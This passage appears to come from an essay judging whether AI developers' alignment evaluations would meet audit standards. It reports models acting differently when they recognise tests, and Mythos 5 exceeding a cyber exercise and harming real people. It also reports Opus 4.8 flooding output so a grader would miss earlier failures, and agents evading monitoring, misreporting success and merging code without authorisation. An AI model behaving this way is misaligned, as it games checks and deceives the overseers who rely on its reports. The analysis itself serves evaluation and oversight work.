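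A test is also less relevant if the target recognises it and behaves differently as a result. Anthropic measured this recognition, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, by adding a question to the end of transcripts from the main test. The question asked Opus 4.8 how likely it was that the session was a test, and Anthropic compared the answers with those for 89 real sessions. Opus 4.8 easily told the fully simulated sessions from the real ones, but had more trouble with sessions that started from real transcripts and used the isolated computer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) separately found that Opus 4.8 could distinguish real sessions from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy.

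Anthropic calls its result concerning but gives three reasons for some reassurance. First, the model judged the simulated sessions less realistic than the real ones, which doesn't mean it found them implausible. Second, when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of evaluation awareness, its behaviour changed only modestly. Third, earlier work on Mythos Preview suggested that most interactions involve no hidden reasoning about being tested.

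The second reason is the most useful, because it concerns behaviour. But a modest change can still matter when a claim is close to its ceiling. Suppose the agent in the running example oversteps in 2% of the sessions it believes are real and 0.5% of those it believes are tests. If the agent recognised every simulated session as a test, even a perfect judge would report 0.5%. Human labels would not reveal the problem, because the judge would have read each session correctly, but none of those sessions would show how the agent behaves when it believes a session is real.

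A test of later Claude models suggests that this effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) added a line to a coding test telling the model that the test was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice spent a couple of days on this one test and calls the result very tentative. Being told about a test is also different from working it out. Still, an auditor who had seen only the 7% would have underestimated the rate without the added line almost fivefold.

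Believing that a situation is artificial can also make a model behave worse. In June 2026, Anthropic tested the behaviour of its new model, Mythos 5, and rated it roughly comparable to Opus 4.8. The following month, AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The incident shows that a model with a good overall rating can still fail seriously in a particular setting. Some of the model's usual safeguards were off, so the result isn't an estimate of how it behaves for customers.

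AISI then recreated the exercise in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that the model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and that its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model thought it was in a simulation. This is good advice for auditors too, since a company will be tempted to dismiss a bad result by saying the model knew it was a test.

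The November 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the same model with different safeguards, keeps the same basic method. It still includes an automated behavioural audit and outside testing by AISI (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Anthropic also reports a measure of evaluation awareness based on the model's internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness appears to have shaped a concrete choice.

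For Mythos 5.2, 43% of the transcripts reached that score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour. Without knowing the direction, an auditor can't even treat the test results as a lower limit on bad behaviour. The 43% figure also comes from a model judge, so it needs the same checks as any other model verdict.

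### Reliability: cannot be told

Opus 4.7 helped assess its successor, Opus 4.8. It summarised the new model's training transcripts, conducted half of the investigations in the main test and graded the whole constitution test. This led the outside critic to object that the card's evaluators came largely from one model family. Anthropic accepts part of this objection. It warns that the constitution scores "may inherit that model's biases", and that a target which reasons like its grader may score well for reasons unrelated to the constitution.

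Anthropic nevertheless doubts that bias explains much of Opus 4.8's strong result, citing the same kind of self-preference test it ran on Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable preference for Claude, but Opus 4.7, which did the grading, showed a small, statistically significant preference of at most 0.4 points on a ten-point scale.

Anthropic is probably right that favouritism had little effect on the ranking. The constitution test compared only Claude models, so a grader that favoured all of them equally would have left their order unchanged. But the test can't detect errors that Opus 4.7 shares with Opus 4.8.

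A score of 0 on the constitution test can also mean either that the response was competent but unremarkable or that the dimension never came up. Suppose honesty under pressure comes up in 100 of 1,000 transcripts, and the model scores −2 every time. If the other 900 score 0, the average is −0.2, which looks close to neutral. An auditor would want the untested cases counted separately.

For the main test, Anthropic compared two investigator models to check whether the choice of investigator mattered. They generally agreed, and switching between them never turned a significant result in favour of one model into a significant result against it. This is reassuring, but it is a weak condition, because switching could still have made a significant difference disappear. Both investigators were also Claude models.

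The Petri results are the best evidence against the critic's objection, because two of the three judges came from other developers and Opus 4.8 still did well. But the card gives only the average of the three judges' scores. If Opus 4.7 underrated Claude's misbehaviour by 0.6 points and the other two judges were accurate, the average would be only 0.2 points too low, and readers could not see why. Publishing each judge's scores would show whether the judges differ on Claude models in particular, but it would not reveal mistakes that all three make.

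Reliability also depends on what the judge receives. To review Opus 4.8's training, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts and had Opus 4.7 summarise each one, then assess the summary. If the summary left out a bad action, the assessment could not catch it. Researchers also read some of the summaries and related transcripts, but an auditor would need to know how often the summaries omit something important.

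The target may interfere with what the judge sees. In one internal Anthropic session, an automated grader was checking whether Opus 4.8 had finished its work, but the grader could see only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript. It kept sending the model back because some tests had failed. Opus 4.8 read the script behind these messages and decided the grader was wrong. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and produced a large volume of clean output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view. Anthropic describes such attempts as very rare, but a judge's error rate on transcripts from cooperative targets won't hold for transcripts that a target has arranged to mislead it.

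Anthropic's judges may still be accurate, but its account of these tests gives no sensitivity or specificity for them, so nobody outside the company can tell how many bad actions the judges miss.

### Human-reviewed sample: not met

Anthropic reports that experts inspected "hundreds or thousands" of the transcripts, in an investigation that took more than a hundred hours of expert time. Reading only some was reasonable, because reading the 2,600 investigations of a single model at ten minutes each would take more than 430 hours.

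But Anthropic says only that it sampled the transcripts "by a variety of means". It doesn't say how many transcripts came from each test, how staff chose them, or how often staff agreed with the judges. If staff mostly read the transcripts that the judges scored worst, an auditor couldn't use their findings to estimate what the judges missed or to correct the average scores.

In one smaller check in the card, for example, Anthropic had Mythos Preview grade 780 transcripts for signs that Opus 4.8 had deliberately done badly on tests of dangerous abilities. A researcher then followed up the five transcripts that scored above 1 out of 10 for deliberate underperformance or above 3 for anything else unusual. In four, Opus 4.8 had been weighing conflicting demands in the task, and in the fifth it had written a line of code hundreds of times by mistake. Anthropic concluded that none of the transcripts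 showed clear signs of deliberate underperformance.

To Anthropic's credit, the thresholds were low enough that even a mild suspicion led to a follow-up. But the conclusion covers all 780 transcripts, and for the other 775 it depends on Mythos Preview's judgment. If people had read a random 59 of those and found nothing, Anthropic could have stated with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% contained a sign a human reader would recognise. Reading them would have taken about ten hours, at ten minutes each.

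Reviewers also have to read the runs carefully. When peralice skimmed the runs that a grader had marked as cheating by Fable 5.2, the flags looked like false alarms because the model's explanations seemed honest. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. A hurried reviewer would have overruled a judge that was right, and an auditor who used that reviewer's labels to correct the judge would have made its figures less accurate.

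### Independence: met only by the outside tests

Anthropic built the target, designed the main test and the constitution test, chose the judges and published the results. An auditor would therefore have to treat these results as information from the company, however carefully its staff worked.

The Petri run is more independent because Meridian Labs and AISI carried it out. They also lightly reviewed some of the results themselves. They found one clear case of seriously concerning behaviour involving AI safety measures, in which Opus 4.8 followed another AI system's instructions. However, Anthropic designed the tool. The scenarios are also public, so an auditor would want to confirm that the model's training data did not include them. Anthropic says it tries to minimise this overlap.

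AISI also ran tests of its own choosing on Opus 4.8, in which the model worked as a research agent inside a simulated AI company. The model never started sabotaging safety research on its own. When testers placed it partway through a sabotage attempt, it continued 1% of the time, compared with 7% for Mythos Preview. AISI advises caution about these results because the tests covered few scenarios and the model could often tell they were artificial. The tests used an early version of Opus 4.8, so an auditor would also need evidence that the released version behaves the same way.

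The terms of outside work also matter. METR (2026) evaluated whether Mythos 5.2 could do AI research, using access to the model and information from Anthropic. The agreement was unpaid, which removes one common source of pressure. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final version.

Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors, as long as they don't unduly influence the conclusions. Readers of METR's summary can't tell whether Anthropic's changes, if it made any, corrected errors or unduly influenced the conclusions. A published list of the edits would settle this. METR deserves credit for stating the terms at the top of its summary.

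These outside groups all reported their own findings, but none gave an opinion on whether Anthropic's evidence supports the conclusions of the alignment section, which an auditor would have to do. METR came closer to an audit in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, where it addressed whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusions about AI research and development.

### Documentation: good for readers, too thin for an auditor

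The card is unusually open about its methods. Anthropic names most of the models it used, defines each measure in the main test, gives 95% intervals and describes its doubts at length. The card also includes a critical review of the draft by another Claude model. Petri's code and scenarios are public, so an outsider could repeat the part of the assessment that used it.

An auditor would need much more information. The account of the main test doesn't include the judge's full instructions or its verdict on each transcript, and it doesn't make clear who did the scoring. The text describes a separate judge model, but according to the notes under the charts, both investigators also scored the investigations. This matters because an investigator that has spent a long session trying to provoke bad behaviour may judge the outcome differently from a model that has only read the transcript.

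The 95% intervals are also easy to misread because they reflect only how much scores vary between investigations. They don't account for failures that the judge misses every time.

It would be unfair to expect all of this in a public document. Financial auditors keep most of their evidence in private files, which readers rely on regulators to inspect. Anthropic may well hold unpublished comparisons between its judges and human reviewers. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit for AI, modelled on the PCAOB, that could hold auditors to account and withdraw their accreditation. Until something like it exists, nobody outside the company has the job of checking such records.

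An audit report would also need to state when its findings expire. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse when any of them no longer holds. Anthropic's assessment mostly covers the model itself. It excludes differences in behaviour caused by changes to Anthropic's apps or external safeguards, so a company that uses Opus 4.8 inside its own coding agent would need separate evidence about that agent.

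### Monitoring real work

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents takes a different approach, because it covers sessions in which staff were doing real work. Recognition of artificial scenarios is therefore much less of a problem, and on relevance to ordinary use this monitoring is stronger than Anthropic's simulated tests. (Anthropic also monitors most of its internal use. For Opus 4.8, it saw attempts to get round a network restriction in under 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.)

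The monitoring is weaker as evidence about how often agents misbehave. Suppose the roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts mentioned earlier came from 20 million sessions, and one session in 1,000 contained an action that deserved such an alert. That would be 20,000 sessions, and 1,000 alerts could have caught at most 5% of them. If the rate were one in 20,000, the same alerts could have caught every one. The number of alerts is consistent with both rates, so to tell which is closer, somebody would have to read a sample of the sessions that raised no alert, or plant known failures among them.

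Outsiders can do this kind of work too, if they can get the transcripts. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a study by Transluce, a research group that builds tools for analysing agents. The study covered 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and Transluce's own use. Agents severely evaded monitoring in about 2% of sessions and seriously misrepresented their success in about 2%. For example, some merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a review agent had approved it.

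These figures are rates in real sessions, so they are closer to the claim in the running example than anything in the Opus 4.8 card. They would still need checking before an auditor could use them. If a judge with 99% specificity had done the counting, about half of a 2% rate could be false alarms.

Real coding sessions also rarely give an agent a chance to sabotage safety research or help build a weapon, so even a perfect reading of all 8,600 would reveal little about what it would do with one. Simulated tests can partly fill this gap. Anthropic's sessions that start from real transcripts and continue on an isolated computer are a promising compromise, because they can put the model in a high-stakes situation and Opus 4.8 found them harder to tell from real work. But Anthropic notes that these transcripts consist almost entirely of the original session, with only a few artificial turns at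 the end, so the model may have been judging mainly the original turns.
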